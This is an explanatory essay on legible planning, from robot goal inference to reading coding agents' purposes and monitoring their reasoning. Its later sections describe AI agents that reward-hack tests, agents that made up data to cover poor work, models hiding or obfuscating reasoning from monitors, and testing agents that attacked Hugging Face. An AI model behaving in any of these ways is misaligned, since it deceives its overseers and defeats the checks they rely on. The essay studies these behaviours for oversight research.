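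Both routes to the left-hand corner take six steps, so choosing the clearer one adds no steps. With the two bottles, the straight reach was the only shortest path, so every signal made the movement longer. When several plans tie for shortest, the agent can choose the most revealing one. An ordinary planner treats these plans as equal. If it picked one of the 15 routes at random, it would start with a sideways step only a third of the time, and the goal would stay ambiguous for 1.3 steps on average.

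An observer who allows for some inefficiency would be less certain. If each step has a cost of one, Dragan and Srinivasa's formula gives the left-hand corner a probability of 0.88 after one step to the left and 0.98 after two. The agent could take both of those steps first without lengthening its path.

### Acting in order to be understood

In other problems, the actions that show the goal most clearly make the plan longer. *Action Selection for Transparent Planning* (MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that stacks lettered blocks to spell either BASH or HABS. An efficient plan for either word can start by moving the H to the table. A robot whose goal is BASH can instead pick up the S, which at that point makes sense only for BASH. It then builds ASH on top of the B. This conveys the goal but leaves the B at the wrong end of the word, so the robot has to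 take the stack apart.

In transparent planning, as MacNally and colleagues define it, the agent aims to convey its goal as efficiently as possible, however far this takes it from achieving the goal. The planner tracks the observer's beliefs as well as the state of the world, and searches for actions that soon make the true goal the best explanation of the agent's behavior. On the grid, a single step to the left conveys the goal to an observer who expects shortest routes, and the other five steps are ordinary planning.

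To predict the observer's beliefs, the planner uses an "observer stereotype", which consists of a method for inferring goals and a set of prior probabilities. MacNally and colleagues tried three. The strictest rules out any goal for which the observed actions are not part of a cheapest plan. The second is more forgiving:

P(actions | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × [cheapest plan for G with the actions − cheapest plan for G without them]))

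The constant β sets how strongly the observer favours goals that the actions serve well. The paper prints the difference with the opposite sign, which would favour the goals that the actions serve worst, but its text makes the intended direction clear. On the grid with β = 1, the observer gives the left-hand corner a probability of 0.81 after a step to the left.

The third stereotype is an observer who looks for landmarks, which are facts that every plan for a goal must make true at some point. On the open grid, only the start and goal cells lie on every route. If landmarks are single cells, this observer learns nothing from a step to the left.

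Across a range of test problems and all three stereotypes, the planner conveyed its goal faster than planners that only pursued it. MacNally and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to assumptions about how the observer infers goals. This can't hold everywhere, because in the grid the same step reveals the goal to one observer but gives another no information about it.

### Counting the goals that remain possible

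Kulkarni and colleagues define legibility without probabilities. Their observer receives a signal for every action, but different actions can produce the same signal. After the agent has finished, the observer works out every state the agent could now be in. A plan is j-legible if at most j of the candidate goals are among those states. The same framework can produce plans that leave at least k goals possible, which hides the true one.

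If the observer can see the whole grid, every finished plan is 1-legible, because the observer sees which corner the agent ends up in. The definition becomes useful when the view is limited. Suppose the observer can count the agent's steps but has only one sensor, which covers the cell to the left of the start. If the agent steps there first, it has five steps left and cannot reach the right-hand corner, which is seven steps away, so the plan is 1-legible. If the agent goes up the middle, the sensor detects nothing and both corners remain possible. An agent whose goal is the right-hand corner could never make this clear, because any sensor record that fits a trip to the right also fits one to the left.

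This observer does not assume that the agent is efficient, so the conclusion holds even if the agent behaves oddly. But the observer misses much of what a person would infer. A person who saw the agent step left would immediately favour the left-hand corner, whereas this observer keeps every goal the agent could still reach.

The definition also doesn't account for timing, because it counts only the goals that remain possible at the end. By this definition, a plan for building a chair is equally legible whether the robot fetches the seat before or after the legs. Justifying the advice to start with the seat requires a measure of how early the observer can identify the goal.

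Deciding whether such a plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows exponentially with problem size. It is hard because the planner must search through sets of states that the observer considers possible, and there are far more of these sets than there are states. Kulkarni and colleagues nevertheless ran their planner on standard test problems and had a physical robot carry out some of its plans in a cooking task.

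### Rewarding the agent for what the observer believes

A more general approach starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step and whose actions may have uncertain results. It specifies the possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for each action. The agent looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the highest expected total reward.

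Miura and Zilberstein (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, make the reward depend on the observer's beliefs too. Their observer-aware Markov decision process adds a set of types, such as the goals that the agent might have, and a function that gives the observer's belief about the type after each step. The agent maximises:

expected sum over time of γ^t × R(state, action, observer's belief)

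The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Rewarding belief in the true goal produces legible behaviour, while rewarding belief in a false goal produces deception. A type need not be a goal. In one example, the type is whether a self-driving car approaching a crosswalk has noticed a pedestrian, who doesn't know if it has. The most legible policy is for the car to brake at once and keep braking until it stops.

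Miura and Zilberstein mostly represent the observer's beliefs with the model that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested on people watching a circle in a maze. It assumes that the probability of an agent choosing an action rises exponentially with how good the action is for the agent's goal. On the grid, with a penalty of one per step and the model's strictness set to 1, an agent that wanted the left-hand corner would first go left with a probability of 0.47, up with 0.47 and right with 0.06. If the agent steps left, the left-hand corner is therefore about seven times as likely as the right-hand one, with a probability of 0.88.

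After two steps to the left, Baker and colleagues' model and Dragan and Srinivasa's both give a probability of 0.98. When the agent then starts up the left-hand edge, the probability stays the same in Dragan and Srinivasa's model, because a trip to the right-hand corner would still waste four steps. In Baker and colleagues' model it rises to 0.99, because the agent has passed up a chance to turn back. Their observer considers the choices the agent made along the way as well as its current position.

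One of Miura and Zilberstein's rewards is a penalty equal to the distance between the observer's belief and certainty about the true goal. Without discounting, the penalties total 0.23 over the six steps of the route that goes left first, and 3.0 for the route up the middle.

The framework can also handle the "something else" hypothesis that Dragan left out of her planner. Miura and Zilberstein add a randomly moving agent to the list of types and penalise behaviour that makes this type more likely. In their maze, an agent rewarded only for legibility made a detour away from both goals, which also made it look more random. When they combined the legibility reward with the penalty, the detour became smaller.

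Planning of this kind is difficult because the best action in a cell depends on what the observer already believes. In the same cell, an agent may still need to signal or may have already convinced the observer. The usual methods for Markov decision processes fail here because they store only one value for each state. Miura and Zilberstein prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the observer updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, which makes it as hard as any problem solvable with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. It remains NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, even if actions always succeed and the agent must always do the same thing in the same state.

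An exact method failed to solve some of the small maze and driving problems within an hour. An approximate method based on simulated runs made behaviour clearer in every problem except one, where the ordinary policy was already the best. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) later introduced approximations with mathematical guarantees. One of them performed about as well as the earlier approximate method, which had no guarantees.

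The framework assumes that the observer is passive, that the agent knows how the observer reasons, and that both see everything that happens. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) relaxes the last assumption by letting the observer miss some of what happens. In one of its grids, the agent takes a longer, more visible route because the direct one would often be out of the observer's sight. The paper also lets what the observer is trying to infer change over time, whereas Miura and Zilberstein's types are fixed. *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2024) adds messages to the agent's options, so that it can plan messages and actions together.

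### Learning to signal without a model of the observer

All these planners need a model of the observer. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, do without one. They use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, and they change what it maximises:

expected reward + β × I(action; goal | state)

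The second term is the mutual information between action and goal, which measures how much an action reduces uncertainty about the goal for someone who can see the current state. A positive β encourages the agent to reveal its goal, while a negative β encourages the agent to hide it.

In the starting cell of the grid, an agent that always goes left for the left-hand corner and right for the right-hand one conveys one bit of information about its goal, the maximum when two goals are equally likely. An agent that goes up in both cases conveys none, and one that chooses at random among the shortest routes conveys a third of a bit.

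Strouse and colleagues trained agents on the same grid but started each run in a random cell. Agents with a positive β moved sideways from the first step. Those with a negative β went up as far as they could before turning, which kept the goal hidden without making the route longer. Agents trained on reward alone ended up with a random mixture of the two habits.

The researchers then trained a second agent that had to reach the same corner but could learn which one only by watching the first agent. The second agent took about 30% longer when the first hid its goal than when the first revealed it. With an ordinary first agent, the time was in between, but closer to the time with one that revealed its goal.

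These observers were neural networks that practised with the agent they were watching, and the researchers reported the best of ten for each agent. A person seeing the agent for the first time has had no such practice and may not understand it, even if mutual information is high. An agent that started to the right whenever it wanted the left-hand corner, and to the left whenever it wanted the right-hand one, would also convey one bit. A trained observer could learn this code, but it would mislead a person. On the grid, the reward for short routes discourages the reversed code, which wastes two steps. When two signals take the same number of steps, the objective doesn't favour the one that people would expect.

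### The cost in larger problems

Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, measured the trade-off involved in making plans clearer in nine standard planning problems. Their method uses an existing planner to generate up to 200 different plans that reach the goal. It then picks the plan with the highest score, which is the average legibility over all its steps minus a penalty for length.

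One measure of how well a plan fits a goal is the minimum cost of reaching the goal divided by the minimum cost of reaching it with a plan that includes the observed actions. After a step to the left on the grid, this ratio is 6/6 for the left-hand corner and 6/8 for the right-hand one. The observer model then turns the ratios into probabilities.

The table gives results for six of the nine problems, averaged over ten versions of each. A value of 1 matches the lowest-cost plan.

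| Problem | Legibility, no length penalty | Length, no length penalty | Legibility, small penalty | Length, small penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the campus problem, plans became about a third more legible with 10% more steps. In the blocks problem, plans became more than six times as long, because the agent could keep repeating loops of actions that each added a little evidence of its goal. This is the same problem as the hand that swung ever further to the right, and the length penalty limits it as the trust region did for the hand. A penalty ten times larger than the one in the table removed nearly all the extra length, but also nearly all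 the extra legibility.

Persiani and Hellström also simulated observers who missed some of what the agent did. When these observers missed a fifth of the details, the gain in the logistics problem fell from 3.08 to 1.70. In the intrusion problem it rose slightly, from 1.00 to 1.07. The researchers conclude that it is hard to predict how large a gain a given problem will allow, so the small grid, where the agent could signal without giving anything up, doesn't show how much an agent must give up to signal elsewhere.

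### Changing the environment instead of the agent

Someone who wants to know an agent's goal but can't control how it plans may still be able to change the environment it acts in. Keren, Gal and Karpas introduced this idea in 2014 as goal recognition design. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes the aim of this approach as modifying the environment so that any agent in it reveals its goal as early as possible.

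*Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) defines worst-case distinctiveness for two goals as the length of the longest opening sequence of actions that plans for both goals share. On the open grid this is four, because an agent heading for either corner can go up the middle for the first four steps.

Blocking the cell directly above the start reduces the figure to zero. The agent must now begin with a step to the left or the right, and only one of these is on a shortest route to its goal. The block does not lengthen the agent's shortest route, because five of the 15 shortest routes to each corner begin sideways and all five remain open. It also works for an agent that does not take legibility into account.

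A stricter measure in the same paper is the length of the longest opening that any two plans share, even if they lead to the same goal. On the grid this is four steps both before and after blocking the cell, because two routes to one corner can be identical except for the order of their last two steps. Blocking the cell helps an observer recognize the agent's goal but not its route.

The guarantee covers only agents that take a shortest route. An agent willing to take eight steps could move one cell to the right, climb to the top row and then cross to the left-hand corner. For five steps it would seem to be heading for the right-hand corner.

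### Explicable, legible, predictable and transparent

Researchers in planning use several words for behaviour that an observer can understand, and they don't always agree on what the words mean. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, a survey later published at a 2019 conference, propose these definitions:

- Explicable behaviour is close to what an observer who knows the goal expects.
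- Predictable behaviour leaves such an observer with few possible ways for the plan to continue.
- Legible behaviour leaves an observer who does not know the goal with few possible goals. Transparent means the same thing.

The grid shows how explicability, legibility and predictability differ. All 15 shortest routes to the left-hand corner are explicable if the observer expects the agent to take a shortest route. The table shows how legible and predictable the agent becomes as it moves.

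| Steps so far | Goals still open if the observer doesn't know the goal | Shortest ways to finish if the observer knows it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 15 |
| One left | 1 | 5 |
| Two left | 1 | 1 |
| One up | 2 | 10 |
| Four up | 2 | 1 |

After four steps up, an observer who knows the goal can predict the rest of the route exactly, but one who doesn't still can't tell which corner the agent is heading for. After one step to the left, the goal is clear, but five shortest routes to it remain. A plan can also become predictable without being explicable. If the agent went left, right, left and left again, only one shortest route to the goal would remain, but the step back would make no sense to the observer.

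By these definitions, Dragan and Srinivasa's "predictable" motion is closer to explicable, because they ask whether the whole movement matches expectations. Chakraborti and colleagues nevertheless list that work under predictability. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) follows the survey's distinctions and expresses all three properties in one probabilistic model. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), however, uses "plan legibility" for cases where the observer knows the goal and tries to infer the plan, which is predictability under the survey's definitions.

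### What people expect of a plan

In their survey, Chakraborti and colleagues point out that people expect a movement to follow a short path, but that tasks have no obvious equivalent because people can have very different ideas of how to do them. Some researchers have therefore asked people to label the actions in a robot's plans, or to judge how far a plan is from what they expected, and trained a model on the answers. Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that a model of the average person will fit a particular person. They also object that someone may be able to say what each action is for even if they didn't expect the plan.

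The methods in this section have rarely been tested with people. Strouse and colleagues, MacNally and colleagues, and Persiani and Hellström all measured success with artificial observers, and Miura and Zilberstein leave experiments with people to future work. The closest human evidence comes from Baker and colleagues' mazes, but the movements there weren't meant to signal anything.

Most of the models also assume an observer who can work out the optimal plan for every goal. Anyone can do this on a grid of 25 cells, but in Persiani and Hellström's logistics problems the optimal plan has about 31 actions on average, and finding it takes a computer. An observer who can't tell efficient actions from detours may miss a signal that depends on the difference.

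## Can the purposes of AI agents be read from their actions?

A language-model agent is an AI system that uses a language model to choose actions, such as running commands or editing files. A person reading the log of those actions as it grows is in a similar position to someone watching a robot's hand cross a table. Both see part of the behaviour and want to know its purpose.

The same arithmetic works in both cases, but the observer needs a short list of candidate goals, a sound idea of what efficient behaviour looks like, and the ability to keep up with the agent. The agent must also aim to be understood, or at least have no reason to mislead. These conditions usually hold when an agent reaches for a bottle, but often don't when it works on a computer.

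### An agent fixes a failing test

Programmers write tests, short pieces of code that run a program on a known input and check the output. Suppose one test fails and a programmer asks an agent to fix the problem. The agent's purpose might be to repair the fault, or it might be to pass the test by any means, such as by making the program give the right answer only for that input. All numbers in this example are invented. The programmer starts with a probability of 0.9 for "repair" and 0.1 for "any means".

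The agent begins by opening the test file. An agent that wants to repair the fault would do this with probability 0.8, because the test shows what the program should do. An agent that only wants to pass the test would do it with probability 0.9. As with the swing that might be a bluff, the programmer multiplies the odds of "repair" by the ratio of these probabilities, 0.8 / 0.9. The odds fall from 9 to 1 to 8 to 1, so the probability of "repair" falls from 0.90 to 0.89. The table shows how different next steps would change this probability.

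| Next step | Probability if the purpose is repair | Probability if the purpose is any means | Probability of repair afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edit to the program | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| Extra tests on new inputs | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Extra tests, if both kinds of agent write them equally often | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.89 |

The ordinary edit is the predictable step, because someone who knew that the agent wanted to repair the fault would think it more than twice as likely as the extra tests. The extra tests are more legible, like the hand's wide swing, because they would be far more unusual from an agent with the other purpose.

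In the last row, the extra tests tell the programmer nothing, like the swings of a robot that bluffs half the time.

A robot's planner can calculate its likelihoods from a cost function. No such calculation gives the 0.02 likelihood for the extra tests. Someone could estimate it by counting how often agents with each purpose write extra tests, but they would need agents whose purposes they already knew.

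### Which purposes to consider

When a robot reaches toward a table with two bottles, the bottles are the candidate goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses at an animal's motive in most situations. There is no comparable list for language models. An obvious candidate is "reduce training loss", meaning the errors that training penalises, but the paper describes this as too abstract to be a likely psychological goal.

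A language model can be the observer if someone supplies the list of possible goals. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that saw the start of a block-stacking task and scored a fixed set of goals. After one action, a model narrowed 21 goals to eight. In another case, it concluded that a single action could not distinguish the goals and gave them all equal probabilities, which is correct when efficient plans for every goal could begin with that action.

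A person supervising a coding agent has to list its possible purposes, and the formula divides all the probability among them. Suppose the agent changes a test's expected answer. A programmer who lists only "repair the code" and "pass the test by any means" will take this as strong evidence for the second, but the agent may have concluded that the test was wrong.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several causes of a bad action. An agent may misunderstand its situation, prefer the wrong outcome, or fail to act on the right information and preferences. These problems can produce the same behaviour, but each needs a different remedy, and only a preference for the wrong outcome concerns the agent's purpose.

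Researchers can reduce the ambiguity through task design, much as changing a grid can make an agent reveal its goal. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks in which the tests contradict the written specification. An agent can pass all the tests only by violating the specification, so passing shows that it put the tests first, unless it misread the specification. Ordinary tasks rarely force this choice, because a real repair and a shortcut will both make the failing test pass.

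### What efficient behaviour looks like

Goal inference also depends on the agent being reasonably efficient. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. The model saw a grid drawn in text and moved one cell at a time towards a goal square.

In one version, the grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The agent reached the goal in almost all of the 100 runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. An observer who expected the agent to act efficiently would think that it wanted the key, or would suspect a locked door somewhere, like the infants who inferred a hidden obstacle. The researchers had given the agent no reason to want the key, and they conclude that the key was a distraction.

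The agent also made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls. A detour is therefore weaker evidence of a hidden purpose when the task is hard, because a struggling agent makes detours anyway. Arghal and colleagues note that experiments on behaviour can identify an agent's goal under strong assumptions, including that the agent pursues the goal optimally. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents.

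Okcu and colleagues recorded 200 runs by the same model in a grid where it did need a key to open a door. They used its moves to estimate how much it valued each position, applying the same kind of exponential rule as Dragan and Srinivasa's observer model. They then predicted its moves from positions they had left out of the estimate.

The estimates also drew on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Predictions using activations from before the model reasoned about its move were right 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. With activations from after the reasoning, accuracy was 45.2%. The method recovered much more structure from the moves of an optimal planner, so the agent's irregular behaviour probably explains part of the difficulty. An observer can often name an agent's goal without being able to predict its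 next move.

An efficient agent may still work in a way that people don't expect. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on the same tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents overwhelmingly wrote programs, even for visual design, where people usually used an application's menus and windows. A designer who found pages of code in the log might suspect something had gone wrong, although the agent was working as it usually does. People had the same trouble with the robot HERB, whose arm they expected to move in several different ways.

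### Whether an observer can keep up

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) measured how soon trained artificial observers could identify an agent's goal. The most accurate observer was right 14% of the time after a tenth of the agent's path, 36% after half and 59% after nine tenths. It was about as accurate with agents it had not been trained on. A supervisor who relied on it would get its most accurate predictions only when the agent had nearly finished.

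Long logs are difficult in a different way, because many weak clues can together matter more than one strong clue. In the failing test example, suppose the agent performs 20 more actions after opening the test file. Each has a probability of 0.50 if the agent is only trying to pass the test and 0.45 if it is trying to repair the fault. No single action changes the probability of "repair" by more than three percentage points, but together they lower it from 0.89 to 0.49. This assumes each action is independent evidence. If one early decision led to all 20, counting them separately would exaggerate their weight.

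OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that after a model built for long tasks behaved in unwanted ways, the company began to monitor whole sequences of actions, because steps that are each acceptable can lead to an unacceptable outcome.

Judging motives after the event can take much more work. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor to find out why. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI's premises and worked with about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged.

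The investigators could not read all the material themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They judged that the attackers seemed to want mainly to learn how a scoring program worked, not to steal answers. The break-in by itself would have been consistent with either motive. The news site The Decoder reports that METR also wants investigators to establish whether agents tried to deceive people and whether training had reinforced the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

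Groups of agents may also become harder to follow as they get better at working together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that compressed signals and role-specific shorthand can make coordination efficient but less legible to people. It leaves open whether every action needs to be legible or whether tools that interpret the record would be enough.

### People who have to step in

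In most experiments on legible motion, people had to name the robot's goal or respond to it. Someone who supervises an agent must also decide whether to stop it. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* studied this decision with a robot arm that put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. Sixty people each watched 64 attempts and pushed the arm somewhere else if they thought it was heading for the wrong place.

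The researchers divided the participants into six groups of ten. For half of the groups, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of its attempts without help, and for the other half in 25%. Within each half, one group saw predictable motion, one saw legible motion, and one saw illegible motion, in which the arm started towards places it wasn't going to. Participants thought the robot was learning from their corrections, but it followed a fixed script.

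Legible motion did not make people significantly better at telling successes from failures, and there was no evidence that it made them correct the robot earlier. The robot's record had more effect on when they stepped in. When the motion was legible, people stepped in after an average of 13.6 seconds with the competent robot and 14.8 seconds with the incompetent one (p < .0001). When it was predictable, the averages were 13.5 and 14.3 seconds (p = .002).

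The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust a competent robot and let it continue for longer. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. The p-values are too low, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because the tests treated every correction as independent although each participant made many. Corrections also came late, with at most 16% of the movement left on average in these groups. By then the goal of even an ordinary movement is nearly clear, which may be why legibility helped so little.

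According to the paper, people failed to correct 11.3% of the incompetent robot's failures but only 2.8% of the competent robot's (p < .0001). These figures conflict with others in the paper. Without correction, the incompetent robot would have failed in 48 of 64 attempts. If people missed 11.3% of those failures, they left about five failures and at most 16 successes uncorrected, so about a quarter of the uncorrected attempts were failures. The paper puts that share at 4.1%.

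The numbers fit together well if the paper swapped the labels of its two measures. People would then have missed 7.1% of the competent robot's failures and 4.1% of the incompetent robot's. This would reverse the published result and support the researchers' prediction that a good record makes people overlook errors. Such an effect would matter for AI agents that usually succeed, but the printed figures can't confirm it or rule it out.

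The paper also reports that people interrupted 9.8% of the competent robot's attempts that would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% of the incompetent robot's (p = .017). With groups of ten, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit of legible motion.

### Reading what the agent writes

Unlike a robot arm, a language-model agent usually writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) reports that models which exploit flaws in their reward or manipulate data often write this explicitly in their reasoning. A monitor that reads the reasoning could therefore catch more misbehaviour than one that checks only actions.

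*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that monitors did much worse when they saw only a model's actions than when they saw its reasoning. The "actions" were the final answers of small models, which contain far fewer clues than a long log of commands, so the gap may be narrower for a working agent.

Agents also describe their goals fairly well when asked. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) gave agents a goal in a simulated trading task and asked them about it at the end, after up to 140,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Their answers generally matched what they had done.

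But an accurate description of an action may not reveal that anything is wrong with it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks to see whether agents would take them. In 681 runs, two judges agreed that the agent had engaged in reward hacking, which means gaining a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. According to a language model's review of what the agents had written, the agent named the shortcut or questioned its validity in 59.3% of the runs. In most of these runs, it presented the shortcut as a successful strategy. It openly questioned the method in only about one run in six.

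The programmer with the failing test could have the same experience. A note that reads "the function now returns the expected value" is true of both a repair and a shortcut, so it hardly changes the odds of either.

Someone reading an agent's reasoning may also learn of a decision only after the agent has in effect made it. Okcu and colleagues interrupted their agent at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move immediately. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through. In 753 cases where the reasoning stated a decision, the choice had nearly always stopped changing before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

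Reasoning may become less informative in newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, although this finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring.

Some researchers use an agent's reasoning as well as its behaviour to judge whether it cheated on purpose. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes models that acknowledged the rules of a game, dismissed the legitimate options and then broke the rules. It adds that a model that cheats once almost always does so again, which makes an accident unlikely. The reasoning is better evidence of intent than the repetition, because a player who has misunderstood a rule will also break it repeatedly.

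Other researchers look for signs of motive inside the model. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used everyday stories to find a pattern of activity that grows stronger as failures accumulate. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, the pattern strengthened over the turns before a model cheated. Weakening it moderately made one of the three models cheat less, but weakening it further led that model to interpret failing tests as passing.

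In another model, the pattern separated cheating from honest success but not from honest failure. In that model, at least, the pattern may show that the work is going badly but not what the agent intends to do. A supervisor could still use it to decide which logs to read more closely.

### Signals that are costly to fake

Words and actions share the weakness in the last row of the failing-test table, because an agent with the wrong purpose may learn to produce them. In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Spence (1973) studied a similar problem among people and showed that a signal can't separate two kinds of people unless it is harder to produce for the kind it is meant to rule out.

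In his main example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, but an employer can't tell them apart before hiring them. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but an amount y of it costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer believes that workers with at least a certain amount of education, y*, are the more productive ones, so it pays them 2 and everyone else 1.

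Suppose y* is 1.5. A less productive worker who got the education would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 they would earn without it. A more productive worker would keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Only the productive workers get the education, so the employer's belief turns out to be correct. The same thing happens for any y* between 1 and 2. But if the education cost everyone 0.75, everyone would get it and the employer would learn nothing from it. However expensive a signal is, it is useful only if it costs some workers more than others.

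The extra tests in the earlier example can work in this way. An agent that has repaired the fault can easily write tests on new inputs that the program will pass. If an agent has only made the program answer correctly for one input, tests that check for correct answers on other inputs will fail until the agent repairs the fault.

The difference in cost disappears if the agent can choose inputs that its shortcut handles. The programmer can restore it by choosing the inputs and hiding them from the agent. Spence distinguishes signals, which an applicant can change, from indices, which an applicant cannot. The commands an agent runs and the explanations it gives are signals. The result of a test it has never seen is closer to an index, but a programmer who relies on such results is checking the agent's work rather than reading its purpose from its actions.

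Costly signals have other limits. Effort is a poor signal for a language model, because a careful explanation that would take a person an afternoon may take the model seconds. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found in *Signaling in the Age of AI* that when the online job market Freelancer.com gave some workers a tool that wrote cover letters, the letters became better tailored to the jobs, but the correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer fell by 52%. The drop was immediate, and it was larger among experienced employers.

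Employers responded by relying more on applicants' work histories, which take a long time to build. A supervisor could similarly give more weight to an agent's record. The record would be better evidence of the agent's ability than of its purpose, just as a robot's honest movements don't rule out deceptive ones later.

Signaling is also a burden for honest agents. In Spence's example, raising y* from 1.1 to 1.9 gives the employer no new information but costs each productive worker another 0.4. Similarly, an agent that documents and demonstrates everything will take longer, and someone has to read what it produces.

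The employer in Spence's model also finds out after hiring how productive each worker is, so mistaken beliefs don't last. The programmer might never discover a shortcut that works on every input anyone tries, and would go on trusting a signal that was no longer reliable.

### Should developers train agents to be legible?

There is a good case for building agents whose actions are easy to understand. A coding agent could reproduce a bug before editing anything and keep the fix separate from any cleanup. Like the agent on the grid that turned left first, it would make its purpose clearer by doing much the same work in a different order. A reviewer could then check the fix without working out which of several hundred changed lines mattered.

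*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes legibility among its principles for AI agents. It distinguishes legibility, which is whether people can understand what an agent did, from auditability, which is whether someone can reconstruct it. It recommends that developers combine summaries of the agent's plans with records of its tool use to give a coherent account of each stage of the work. This approach mostly explains the agent's behaviour, whereas legible motion involves choosing behaviour that needs less explanation.

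There appears to be little published research on training language-model agents to choose actions that reveal their intent more clearly. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) comes close, reporting that teams of artificial agents collaborated more efficiently when their members could act legibly. But teammates with a common task have little reason to mislead each other.

Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, trained a model for long tabletop tasks to generate its next action together with a sentence about it. In many cases, generating the two together improved both. An agent can therefore announce its actions without becoming less capable, but the sentence conveys only the next step, not its purpose.

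The main objection to training for legibility is that developers can reward only what an observer believes about an agent's purpose, not the purpose itself. An agent with any purpose can benefit from producing the rewarded belief. In the failing-test example, suppose training rewards agents whenever the programmer becomes more confident of "repair". Agents that aim only to pass then have as much reason as the others to write extra tests. If their probability of doing so rises from 0.02 to 0.1, the extra tests raise the probability of "repair" to 0.96 instead of 0.99, and if it rises to 0.3, the tests don't raise the probability of "repair" at all.

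The programmer may not notice the change. If they still used the old figures, they would think that about one in 120 agents that wrote extra tests had the wrong purpose, when the true figure was one in nine. The agents would look more trustworthy than before training, although their purposes had not changed.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* found that agents often covered up poor work by making up data or misusing advanced tools. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that future models may have incentives to hide their reasoning. Researchers who work on monitoring call this obfuscation, a risk named in the title of a paper cited by *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

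The objection is strongest against rewarding an agent for raising an observer's confidence. It is weaker against fixed working rules, such as keeping repairs separate, because these help a reviewer check the result whatever the agent wants. Developers can also keep some checks out of training so that an agent doesn't learn to satisfy them.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* argues that readable and faithful reasoning is useful only if a monitor can use it to detect dangerous behaviour. The same standard would suit legible actions. An experiment could give the same training in legible behaviour to agents that want to repair the fault and agents that only want to pass, then ask observers to tell them apart. Researchers could create the second kind by instructing an agent to pass by any means. But an agent that follows such an instruction may leave different traces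 from one that acquired the purpose in training, so observers who can identify the instructed agent might still miss the other.
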